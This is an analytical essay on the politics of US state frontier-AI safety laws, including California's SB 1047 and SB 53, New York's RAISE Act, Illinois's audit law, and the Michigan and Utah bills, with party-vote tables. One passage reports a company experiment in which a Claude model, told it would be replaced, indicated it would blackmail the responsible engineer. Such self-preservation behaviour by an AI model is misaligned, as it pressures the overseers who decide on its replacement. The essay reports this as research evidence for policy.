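In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy at the time, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk about being afraid of AI. He compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark really are creatures. He reported that Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed to act as if it knew it was a tool, and that AI systems had begun to write some of the code used to build their successors. He asked the AI industry to listen more to the public, and the public to force companies to disclose what they knew.

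Clark named no state bill, but suspicious readers could have found some support for their suspicions. He remarked that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and the disclosure he wanted resembles what SB 53 had just made mandatory.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied in a post on October 14. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies bend their industry's rules to their own advantage. Here the alleged method is burdening smaller rivals with paperwork.

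The charge doesn't explain well where the state laws came from. Anthropic had declined to support SB 1047 until Wiener amended it, and it endorsed SB 53 only in September 2025, shortly before the final votes. Gizmodo found little evidence that the company caused states' AI rules. Anthropic also says it helped design SB 53's exemption for smaller developers. Republicans weren't alone in suspecting Anthropic's motives, though. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, which is scathing about Sacks, says many critics of the industry also consider warnings like Anthropic's self-serving.

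The exchange became openly partisan a few days later. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks answered that the real issue was Anthropic's plan to bring in "Woke AI" and other AI rules by the back door, using "Blue states like California".

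Sacks, a White House official, gave Republicans a very clear party cue by telling them that AI rules came from Democratic states and belonged with what they disliked about the left. He chose which states to name and what to associate with them. SB 53 has nothing to do with "woke AI", and Texas and West Virginia had also passed AI laws that year, as The New Republic points out.

Anthropic tried to show that it was not partisan. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), quoted Vice President Vance with approval in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, listed the company's federal contracts and said that it hired from both parties. He also said that the company preferred a federal standard but had backed SB 53 because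 AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

Sacks would very likely have gone after Anthropic even if no state had acted. By March 2026, MRC Free Speech America was reporting complaints about the former Biden officials Anthropic had hired and the limits it set on military use of its models. Trump had attacked the company over those limits in February. Neither complaint depends on California's legislation, but Sacks's phrase about blue states does, and he used it three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53.

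### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode, which had three full-time employees and was then working on SB 53, also received one. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reports that Calvin accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. OpenAI had asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed the bill to make the accusation public because he didn't want the story to become about Encode and OpenAI.

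Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, but it says Musk doesn't fund it. According to The Decoder, Kwon also said that OpenAI never opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on fitting it to other standards. In them, OpenAI asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Calvin thought this could exempt the largest developers from key requirements.

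Most of this would have happened without a state campaign. Only the demand about SB 53 clearly depended on one. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, all as part of the Musk case. One was the San Francisco Foundation, which had criticized OpenAI over its charitable assets. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI wanted what amounted to a list of everyone the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

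The subpoenas did little to make AI safety look Democratic, because the implied secret backer was Musk, who had spent heavily to elect Trump. Like the 2024 attacks on donors, they were an attempt to present advocates as fronts for someone richer. They may have backfired, since OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

### The executive order and its draft

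On November 20, 2025, a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked, and the administration then appeared to pause it, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). The consumer group Public Citizen noted that the draft singled out one California law and one Colorado law. The draft called California's SB 53 a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a significant catastrophic risk.

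The draft also blamed state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", wording that very nearly became the president's official reasoning. Sacks had insulted Anthropic in almost the same words during a social media argument five weeks earlier, and The New Republic guessed that he was the likely author of the draft.

The version Trump signed on December 11, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drops the passage on SB 53 and the line about fear. The only state law it names is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Trump says may force AI models to give false answers. The order directs the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money.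 The order also calls for a proposal to Congress that would override conflicting state laws, but not those on child safety, data centers or states' own use of AI.

SB 53 isn't safe under the signed order. The order's named exceptions don't include laws on catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Department must look for laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. Sacks said the administration would protect "kid safety" and push back on the most onerous laws, according to LAist. In the order, Trump objects to a patchwork of state rules and to left-wing bias in AI, but the text leaves out his view that catastrophic risk is a fantasy.

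The order also gave Democrats a cue. The Governor of California's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) listed safeguards against "catastrophic harms" among the protections Trump was threatening. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 a little over fourteen months earlier, was now defending its successor against a Republican president. Republicans were less united. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, noted that governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida had reacted with alarm to reports of the order.

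### What the state fights supplied

Opponents chose to make a party argument, but the advocates still bear some responsibility. Anyone planning a campaign in Sacramento could have predicted that somebody would eventually attack it as Californian, so the attack counts among the campaign's drawbacks. With SB 53, Sacks could point to a recent law, a Democratic governor and a corporate supporter. If Michigan had passed the first frontier AI law, he could still have accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, but "Blue states like California" would have made little sense.

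Some people in the White House also seem to have cared about SB 53 in particular. Just before the bill's final votes, Albergotti (2025) cited an unnamed source in a Semafor column, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, and reported that the White House saw the bill as "another reason" to block state AI laws. The word "another" implies that the White House already had reasons, and it must have, since Republicans had tried to pass the moratorium that spring. Like Sacks, OpenAI used California's reputation against the bill. The column quotes its warning that lawmakers might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to a California environmental law that many people blame for the state's housing shortage.

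The doomer label and the charge of regulatory capture both came before Wiener's outline, and Trump opposed Biden's AI order before SB 1047. The Republican platform came later, but California did not influence it. Together, these probably explain most of the advocates' bad reputation in the industry and much of the Republican suspicion of AI rules in general.

The claim that catastrophic risk itself is a blue-state concern is newer. Critics of SB 1047 linked the concern to California in 2024, but the White House took up the claim only in October 2025, after SB 53 had become law. National politics might have produced something similar anyway, given how readily Sacks mixed safety rules with "woke AI". But this part of the partisan coding can't be dated to before California acted, and the form it took depended on a law like SB 53. Trump also didn't need the claim, since he could make the case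 against state AI laws in December with Colorado's law alone.

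## The case that visibility and credibility were worth the price

Supporters of the state campaigns can accept that they did some partisan and reputational damage and still think they were worthwhile. Scott Wiener, Encode and Representative Lori Trahan argue roughly this. Catastrophic risk went from a speculative worry to the subject of duties that a state attorney general can enforce, and advocates could not have gained that credibility by waiting for Congress.

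Wiener gave his fullest account on a Lawfare podcast, *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). Startup founders and AI lab employees had invited him to dinners where they said they worried that safety depended on non-binding pledges. The heads of the major labs had promised Congress, the White House and a summit in Seoul that they would test their models. Wiener said he wanted to put those promises into law, "and now they all hate that".

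Wiener also had his own reasons to doubt that Congress would act. California passed a net neutrality law and a data privacy law in 2018, and seven years later Congress had passed no equivalent of either. Wiener complained at length about Republicans, but he said Congress had passed almost no significant technology regulation since the 1990s, even when Democrats controlled it.

Trahan adds that if the moratorium had passed, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have disappeared before they took effect, and Illinois would have no audit law. For two years, she writes, supporting AI safety in Washington was mostly defensive work. State lawmakers now ask how far they can go rather than whether to act.

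The argument against waiting for Congress seems right, because advocates who waited would have nothing to show for it yet. But that doesn't mean Sacramento was a better place to start than a Republican state.

### How much attention the bills drew

Wiener's evidence that SB 1047 was visible is anecdotal. He gives no counts of news stories or surveys of how many people had heard of the bill, so his account is better evidence of who noticed it than of how many did.

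Hardly anyone noticed Wiener's bill at first. When he published his outline in September 2023, he texted the link to venture capitalists and technology executives, including people he expected to dislike it, and "you could hear a pin drop". Before introducing the bill, he sent drafts to several future opponents, some of whom thought it looked reasonable. The first three months after its introduction were quiet too. The fight began when a few large accounts that favor faster AI development attacked it on Twitter. Wiener recalls Newsom saying that the bill had created its own weather system.

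If he's right about the order of events, SB 1047's opponents generated much of its publicity. The history of SB 53 fits this. Transformer reported that in 2025 the industry made most of its objections in Wiener's office instead of in public op-eds. SB 53 passed with less public controversy than SB 1047, which had failed.

The quality of the attention was also mixed. Wiener says both supporters and opponents described SB 1047 as a much bigger bill than it was. Some opponents told developers they could go to jail if other people misused their products, a claim Transformer calls misleading. People who first heard of AI safety through that claim may have formed a worse opinion of the field.

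It is harder to tell whether the fight reached people outside the industry. Wiener said that technology workers had stopped him on the street to thank him, but that AI didn't matter to San Franciscans as much as housing, health care or climate change. He also cited polls that put support for SB 1047 close to 80% statewide, including one that supporters and opponents had run together. Kevin Frazier, one of the hosts, doubted the value of such polls and compared them to asking people whether quasars will end the world. Even if the polls were sound, people can approve of a bill that a pollster has just described to them without having heard of it before. SB 1047 clearly became famous among people who build, fund or regulate AI, but Wiener's examples don't show that it became famous with anyone else.

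### Which companies changed their position

OpenAI's position changed the most. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, sought changes to SB 53 in 2025 without formally opposing it, and supported the Illinois bill in 2026. That April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was still well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel", as Dougherty reports.

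Anthropic's position changed less, since it had come to view SB 1047 favorably after Wiener amended it. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, it was the first large AI company to back SB 53. It was also the only frontier developer among the supporters and opponents listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

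Google opposed SB 1047 but not SB 53, according to Brookings, though it and OpenAI both stressed that they wanted federal law to override differing state rules. Meta shows less sign of changing its position. In August 2025 it launched a California super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Transformer described the group's purpose as discouraging AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed a second super PAC with the same aim, so OpenAI's shift was less clear-cut than its testimony in Illinois suggests.

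These changes are weaker evidence of persuasion than they look, because the bills changed too. A company that fights a bill with heavy liability and tolerates one without it may have held the same view throughout. Illinois is a better test, since its law brought back the yearly audits that California had dropped. Much of the industry lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Still, OpenAI already had to prepare for similar laws in California and New York, so a third similar law added relatively little burden and was probably better for the company than a different kind of law.

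The trade groups' arguments also changed. In 2024, critics often called the risks hypothetical. A year later, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that SB 53 ignored "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models", and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. The groups still wanted a weaker bill, and their letter, which the committee reprinted, asked for smaller penalties and 60 days to fix violations. But they were now arguing about which models the state should cover instead of denying the danger.

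The best evidence that the idea gained credibility is probably the report by Newsom's expert group. Wiener says that two of the group's three leaders had opposed SB 1047. Transformer found that the group's recommendations still mostly matched the policies Newsom had just vetoed, apart from legal liability. This endorsement would not exist without SB 1047 and its veto.

SB 53's list of supporters is less impressive than its length suggests. It includes the University of California, the state labor federation and an ironworkers' council, but many of the other names are small AI safety groups, and Encode appears three times under slightly different names.

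### The prediction that developers would leave

Opponents of California's rules warned that AI developers would leave the state. Eleven months after SB 53 took effect, Trahan wrote that California "remains home to many of the world's top AI companies". The statement is broad and includes no count of firms or jobs that moved, but the departure of a leading developer would have been hard to miss.

The prediction has not been fully tested, though. It was most plausible for SB 1047, which threatened companies with much larger penalties and never became law. Eleven months is also a short time for a company to move.

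Moving would not have helped much. Wiener told the podcast's hosts that both of his bills applied to companies doing business in California, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also covers developers based elsewhere. A company that moved its headquarters to Austin would still have to obey both laws unless it also gave up its customers in those states. Frazier pointed out that some San Francisco companies were using data centers in Texas, but they were doing so before SB 53 took effect, and a company can rent computers elsewhere without leaving. So the prediction looks wrong so far, mostly because the laws gave developers little reason to go.

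### One duty through four bills

All four bills would require developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Tracing that requirement from SB 1047 to Illinois shows fairly precisely what the advocates won.

SB 1047 called the plan a safety and security protocol and required developers to have one before they began training a model. According to the bill's text on LegiScan, the protocol had to include protections that, if carried out successfully, would amount to reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer had to describe its tests, including how they accounted for later modifications to the model, and the conditions for a full shutdown. It also had to state its commitments objectively enough for an outsider to check them and put senior staff in charge of compliance. The public would have seen a redacted copy, and the attorney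 general could have requested the full one.

SB 53 renamed the plan a frontier AI framework and removed the standard it had to meet. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten topics, such as the thresholds it uses to recognize dangerous capabilities, its security for unreleased models and its response to incidents. According to the committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Wiener's rationale on the podcast was that a company that decided to have no safety policy would have to admit it, and the embarrassment would deter most companies from making that choice. The statute is a little stricter because it requires a large developer to write a framework, but the framework can be weak.

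Much of the older duty remained. Developers must still follow their plans, review them every year and publish important changes within 30 days. SB 53 also added coverage of risks from models that a company uses only internally, and it banned materially false statements about compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

The signed RAISE Act copies the ten topics, but New York changed the wording to require that a developer describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. This might make vague answers harder to defend, but the law doesn't define how much detail is enough.

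The Illinois General Assembly returned to California's wording and added the yearly audit. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the law's requirements, including the duty to comply with the framework. The auditor must also assess whether the developer has given senior staff real power over compliance, which revives part of SB 1047. A developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result, but it can make auditors work on its premises and can restrict their note-taking.

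| The published safety plan | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as signed | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard it must meet | Reasonable care against unreasonable risk | None | None | None |
| Detail | Enough for an outsider to check compliance | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
| Conditions for a full shutdown | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
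| Internal use as a separate topic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty in force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Source | LegiScan | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly |

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and the company wants to release the model with a weak filter. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release if the remaining risk was unreasonable, whatever the company's plan allowed. The three laws that passed mainly hold the company to its own plan, so they don't stop a release that the plan allows. If the release breaks the plan, California can seek a fine of up to $1 million, and from 2028 an auditor in Illinois should catch the breach.

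### What the weaker laws are worth

The example supports the objection that these laws passed only after legislators had removed their strongest parts. Legislators cut more from SB 53 even in its last weeks. Their September amendments removed audits from 2030, fines of up to $10 million, whistleblower protection for contractors and a power for the attorney general to update which companies the law covered. According to the committee, these amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns.

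New York may have made a similar cut. The NYU Stern Center reports that the state first passed an audit requirement and then quietly removed it in negotiations. But Phillips-Robins and Singer found no such requirement in the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, so if there was one, it was probably removed before then.

Supporters can't take full credit for both a serious law and the companies' acceptance of it, because the cuts helped win that acceptance. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought concessions couldn't win over every opponent of SB 53. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," he told Transformer.

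Anthropic defends a modest law by arguing that developers might otherwise cut back their safety programs and disclosures to keep up with competitors. This is a good argument, but SB 53 only partly addresses the risk. A company can still weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification, though having to do so publicly may discourage it.

The laws also require things that companies were not already doing. Phillips-Robins and Singer noted in July 2025 that no major developer published risk assessments for models it used only internally. The original SB 53 would have required this. The final version instead requires large developers to send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the state keeps them confidential. This is worse for the public than the original plan, but it gives officials regular information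 about systems that nobody outside the companies could otherwise see. Transformer also suggests that published safety policies could help judges decide what counts as reasonable care in future lawsuits, in which case the courts might restore some of the liability that Wiener gave up.

Some evidence also suggests that weak laws led to stronger ones. Illinois added audits within a year of SB 53's signing. Trahan writes that California will soon certify independent evaluators who work with frontier labs, and that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. However, no state has restored SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, the provision that would have let a state stop a dangerous model.

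### Whether the standing carries over to Republicans

Advocates won most of this credibility with Democratic governors and legislators, and Wiener did little to extend it to Republicans. On the podcast, he said that "nihilists" were running the federal government and called the president "insane" while explaining why California couldn't wait for Washington. Many of his constituents would agree, but a Republican who was unsure about AI safety would have heard its best-known legislator treat it as part of the resistance to Trump.

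Some Republicans have adopted the policy anyway. Sarah Lightner's Michigan bill also required a published safety protocol. Illinois Senate Republicans told constituents that SB 315 followed laws in California and New York, apparently without expecting this to count against the bill. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who opposed SB 1047, is now Trahan's partner on a federal bill.

This shows that the policy's origins don't rule out Republican support, but not that the victories in California and New York produced that support. Lightner introduced her bill before either state had enacted a frontier AI law, and any of these Republicans may have been reacting to AI itself.

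### Whether the models did more than the bills

AI improved so much between 2024 and 2026 that legislators might have taken catastrophic risk seriously without any campaign. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, argued that AI's dangers were no longer theoretical. He cited an AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility, and alluded to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had considered too dangerous as a cyberweapon to release publicly. Two years earlier, Zoe Lofgren could call such risks hypothetical and be taken seriously in her own party. That became harder mainly because AI models had grown more capable and people had used them to cause harm.

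The companies supplied much of the evidence in California as well. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office quotes the governor's expert group as finding that frontier companies' own reports showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". The Assembly committee's analysis describes an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model, told that it would soon be replaced, indicated that it would blackmail the engineer responsible. Companies published such material before any state required it. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model. The law may therefore have contributed to some later warnings, but not to the most influential early ones.

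The timing suggests that the bills drew attention to AI first and the models did so later. In Wiener's account, attention surged in 2024 after online attacks on SB 1047, and he doesn't mention a new model or an accident that could have caused it. By 2026, legislators in Illinois could cite real incidents and would probably have worried about AI even if SB 1047 had never existed.

But they would have had a harder time turning the worry into law. Illinois could take its definitions, revenue threshold and ten topics from a statute that was already in force and the largest developers had adapted to. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the shared template a national standard in practice. A Republican state's statute could have served just as well, but no Republican state had enacted one when Illinois needed it.

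## Did lawmakers divide by party?

Most Republicans in the California Assembly declined to support either SB 1047 or SB 53, but more Republicans supported SB 53 than SB 1047. California offers the best test of whether the fight over SB 1047 turned AI safety into a Democratic cause, because Scott Wiener brought both bills before the same chamber about a year apart. If it had, Republican legislators should have kept opposing frontier bills after 2024, even though the later bills required much less.

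### The two votes in California

The California State Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, 2024 (*Assembly Daily Journal*, 2024). The journal lists names without parties. Matching each name to a party shows that Democrats voted 46 to 7 for the bill and Republicans voted 9 to 2 against it.

Of the 53 Democrats who voted, 46 (86.8%) supported the bill. Of the 11 Republicans who voted, 2 (18.2%) supported it, a gap of 68.6 percentage points between the parties.

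The California State Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on September 12, 2025 (*Assembly Journal*, 2025). Of the members who voted, all 55 Democrats and 4 of the 11 Republicans (36.4%) supported it. The gap in support between the parties was about 64 percentage points, slightly smaller than the year before.

This calculation leaves out members who didn't vote. In the California Assembly, not voting has the same effect as voting no, because a bill needs a majority of all 80 seats to pass. Six of the 17 Republicans did not vote on SB 1047, and 9 of the 20 did not vote on SB 53. They were at the Capitol, since all six voted on the next bill after SB 1047 and all nine voted on a vehicle bill shortly after SB 53.

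With every member counted, support for the frontier bills rose from 74% to 92% among Democrats and from 12% to 20% among Republicans, so the gap between the parties grew from 62 to 72 percentage points.

The gap between the parties shrank or grew depending on how one counts members who did not vote. But Republican support rose either way, and the gap grew under the second method only because Democrats, seven of whom had voted against SB 1047, united behind SB 53. The critics' theory does not predict this pattern, though the numbers are tiny, since Republican support rose by only two votes.

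The two Assembly Republicans who supported SB 1047, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, had left by 2025, so none of the four Republicans who voted for SB 53 had voted for the earlier bill. Eight of the nine Republicans who had opposed SB 1047 were still in the Assembly. Two of them, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, voted for SB 53, two voted against it, and four did not vote.

Four of the seven Democratic opponents had also stayed, and three of them switched to yes. The milder bill reduced opposition in both parties, which suggests that many members were responding to what the bills required. I'd expect a Republican who had dismissed the whole subject as a Democratic cause to vote no twice, as two did, but I'd expect the same from one who dislikes any regulation of business.

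### Compared with other technology bills

Republicans in the California legislature vote against a lot of regulation, so a gap of 64 or 69 points between the parties means little by itself. The table compares the frontier bills with other technology bills that the Assembly voted on in the same sittings, using votes recorded in the same two journals.

| Bill | Democrats, yes–no | Republicans, yes–no | Gap among those voting | Gap among all members |
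|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, frontier AI (2024) | 46–7 | 2–9 | 69 | 62 |
| AB 2655, election deepfakes (2024) | 59–0 | 0–8 | 100 | 95 |
| SB 918, social media platforms (2024) | 58–0 | 17–0 | 0 | −6 |
| SB 53, frontier AI (2025) | 55–0 | 4–7 | 64 | 72 |
| SB 274, license-plate readers (2025) | 41–9 | 0–20 | 82 | 68 |
| SB 11, AI technology (2025) | 60–0 | 19–0 | 0 | 5 |

Republicans objected to particular kinds of rules, but the parties did not divide over technology in general. Every Republican in the Assembly voted for SB 918, and all but one voted for SB 11, which dealt with AI directly.

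The frontier bills fell between these extremes. No Republican voted for AB 2655 or SB 274, but a few voted for each frontier bill. Mathis voted against AB 2655, the election bill, on the same afternoon that he supported SB 1047. If members who did not vote are counted, SB 53's party gap was 72 points, slightly larger than SB 274's. SB 274's gap was smaller because nine Democrats voted against it, not because it had more Republican support.

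The four comparison bills make it hard to argue that frontier AI had become unusually partisan in Sacramento by September 2025. The split looks like the usual one over regulating companies, with slightly more Republican support. However, four bills can't represent two whole sessions, and choosing different ones would change the gaps between the parties.

### How opposition to SB 1047 grew

The best roll-call evidence for the critics comes from the fight over SB 1047. The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy lists the committee and floor votes, and the number of no votes rose as the bill became famous.

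| Date in 2024 | Vote on SB 1047 | Yes–no |
|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate committee | 9–0 |
| April 23 | Senate committee | 11–0 |
| May 16 | Senate committee | 5–0 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| June 18 | Assembly committee | 8–0 |
| July 2 | Assembly committee | 9–1 |
| August 15 | Assembly committee | 11–3 |
| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Full Senate, on the amended bill | 30–9 |

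The early votes are not evidence of Republican support. Democrats held 32 of the 40 Senate seats that May, so the 32–1 vote is consistent with every Democrat voting yes, one Republican voting no and the other seven not voting. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) shows a similar pattern in an 8–0 committee vote, in which eight Democrats voted yes and all three Republicans were absent.

Republicans seem to have gone from not voting to voting no. Wiener was weakening the bill at the time, so its text can't easily explain the change. The change fits the critics' account, in which Republicans learned which side to take from a loud fight in a Democratic capital.

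But Democrats began voting no that summer too, and their own party's association with the bill hardly explains that. The industry's campaign, which reached members of both parties between May and August, probably accounts for much of the shift. Legislators also often let a bill through its early stages and examine it closely only when it is about to become law.

Republican support for SB 53 probably fell between the Senate's votes in May and September 2025. The bill first passed 37–0, and the ayes listed in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) include all ten Republican senators. Wiener had not yet added the duty to publish a safety framework. The Senate approved the finished bill 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). If the eight were all Republicans, as seems likely, at most two of the ten voted for the version that became law. Those who switched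 may simply have done so because the bill had changed.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act had one Republican cosponsor in the Senate, Tony Palumbo, who did not habitually side with Democrats. The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025) shows that on June 12, 2025, Palumbo was among the 18 senators who opposed the governor's parole board nominees and the 14 who opposed a Democratic change to the General Business Law, which the RAISE Act also amends. However, a single cosponsor is much weaker evidence than a roll call by party and can't show whether the partisan gap was larger or smaller in Albany than in Sacramento.

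Illinois is more informative. Its audit bill, SB 315, passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 in May 2026 (Governing, 2026). House members who voted did not split by party. Democrats held 78 of the 118 House seats, so at least 32 Republicans must have voted for the bill.

The Senate totals also limit how large the party gap could have been in that chamber. Democrats held 40 of the 59 seats and 57 senators voted, so at least 17 Republicans voted. Even if all five no votes came from Republicans, at least 12 of those 17 (71%) supported the bill, compared with 100% of voting Democrats. The gap was therefore at most about 29 points.

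If the earlier campaigns had made frontier safety a Democratic cause, one would expect the opposite result. By May 2026 Illinois Republicans could have learned from the White House that such rules came from "Blue states like California", and the Illinois bill followed California's text. It also added the yearly audit that California had dropped, so the result can't be explained by the bill being weaker than California's.

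There are two reasons not to read too much into Republican support for SB 315 in Illinois. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies the bill would affect, backed it, which gave Republicans who worry about burdening business less reason to object. Republicans were also too small a minority to decide whether the bill passed, so neither the White House nor the industry had much reason to pressure them.

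The party gap did not clearly grow from 2024 to 2026. Among California Assembly members who voted, it was 69 points in 2024 and 64 in 2025, and it was zero in the Illinois House in 2026. These votes were on different bills, and the Illinois vote involved different legislators, so they don't show a trend as repeated polls would. But a damaging party split should have appeared somewhere in these votes, and the gap grew only if California members who didn't vote are counted.

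### Michigan's bill

Republicans wrote their own frontier safety bills in Michigan and Utah, the kind of states where critics say advocates should have started.

Sarah Lightner introduced House Bill 4668 in Michigan on June 24, 2025. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) describes it as a bill to make large developers manage the "critical risks" of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other AI products. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) compared it with the RAISE Act, which had cleared the New York legislature that month. Michigan's companion bill, House Bill 4667, would have created new felonies and mandatory prison sentences for the criminal use of AI. None of the Democratic states' frontier laws includes such penalties, and they may have helped present the package as addressing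 crime as well as corporate regulation.

At least some of the people behind California's SB 53 also worked with Republicans in Michigan, though they did so after SB 1047, when critics would say the damage was done. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, testified for both Michigan bills. He told legislators that AI "increasingly behaves in ways that its creators struggle to control", according to *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, from the Lansing news service MIRS. Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a Michigan native, also testified. MIRS reported that the main bill covered developers spending more than $100 million a year on development.

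The House Judiciary Committee approved the main bill without changes on September 10, 2025, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025). The House sent it to a second committee the next day, and LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025) listed it as still in committee in March 2026.

Conservative opponents in Michigan attacked the bill on its merits. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, called the proposed requirements burdensome and predicted that they would drive AI development out of the state, "likely to China or other Asian economies". Opponents of SB 1047 had made much the same prediction about California, and that argument doesn't depend on which party wrote the bill.

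The White House is not known to have intervened. Michigan also had a divided legislature, with a Republican House and a Democratic Senate, and most bills die in committee even when one party controls both chambers. The bill could have failed because Republicans disliked the idea, or through ordinary neglect. A Republican sponsor and bipartisan interest were not enough to pass it, which is a reason to lower estimates of what an earlier campaign in Lansing could have achieved.

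### Utah's bill and the White House

Utah is a better test, because Republicans hold large majorities in both chambers and the bill had momentum. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced House Bill 286 for the 2026 session. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow plans for public safety and child protection, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The bill would also have given legal protection to employees who raised alarms.

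Apart from the child-protection plans, the bill is close to SB 53. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, a reprint of the sponsor's announcement, says the bill was meant to guard against "the most severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Utah's Republicans did not vote as if the idea belonged to Democrats when the bill came before its first committee, which passed it unanimously, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. By then, California and New York had both enacted their laws, and President Trump had signed the order against state AI laws.

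On February 12, 2026, the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), declaring categorical opposition to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gives no reasons and proposes no changes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it went to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader in the state Senate, and that the White House was also pressing Fiefia to abandon the bill.

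The House debated the bill a few days later. Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means putting it on hold. Utah Public Radio (2026) reports that the bill never received a final vote.

The timing makes it very likely that the memo stopped the bill. The failure of another AI bill that session suggests that some legislators also had doubts of their own. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reports that a bill on companion chatbots passed the House 68–1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, and that four AI-related bills failed in all. However, the chatbot bill at least reached a vote in the Senate. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, found that other AI bills were still moving in late February while HB 286 was stuck, including two on nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, so the legislature was still willing to regulate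 AI in general.

Some conservatives were angry at the White House for opposing HB 286. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused it of going back on its assurance that it would leave child-safety laws alone. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) defended the bill as modest, saying it created no new agency and gave private lawyers no new right to sue.

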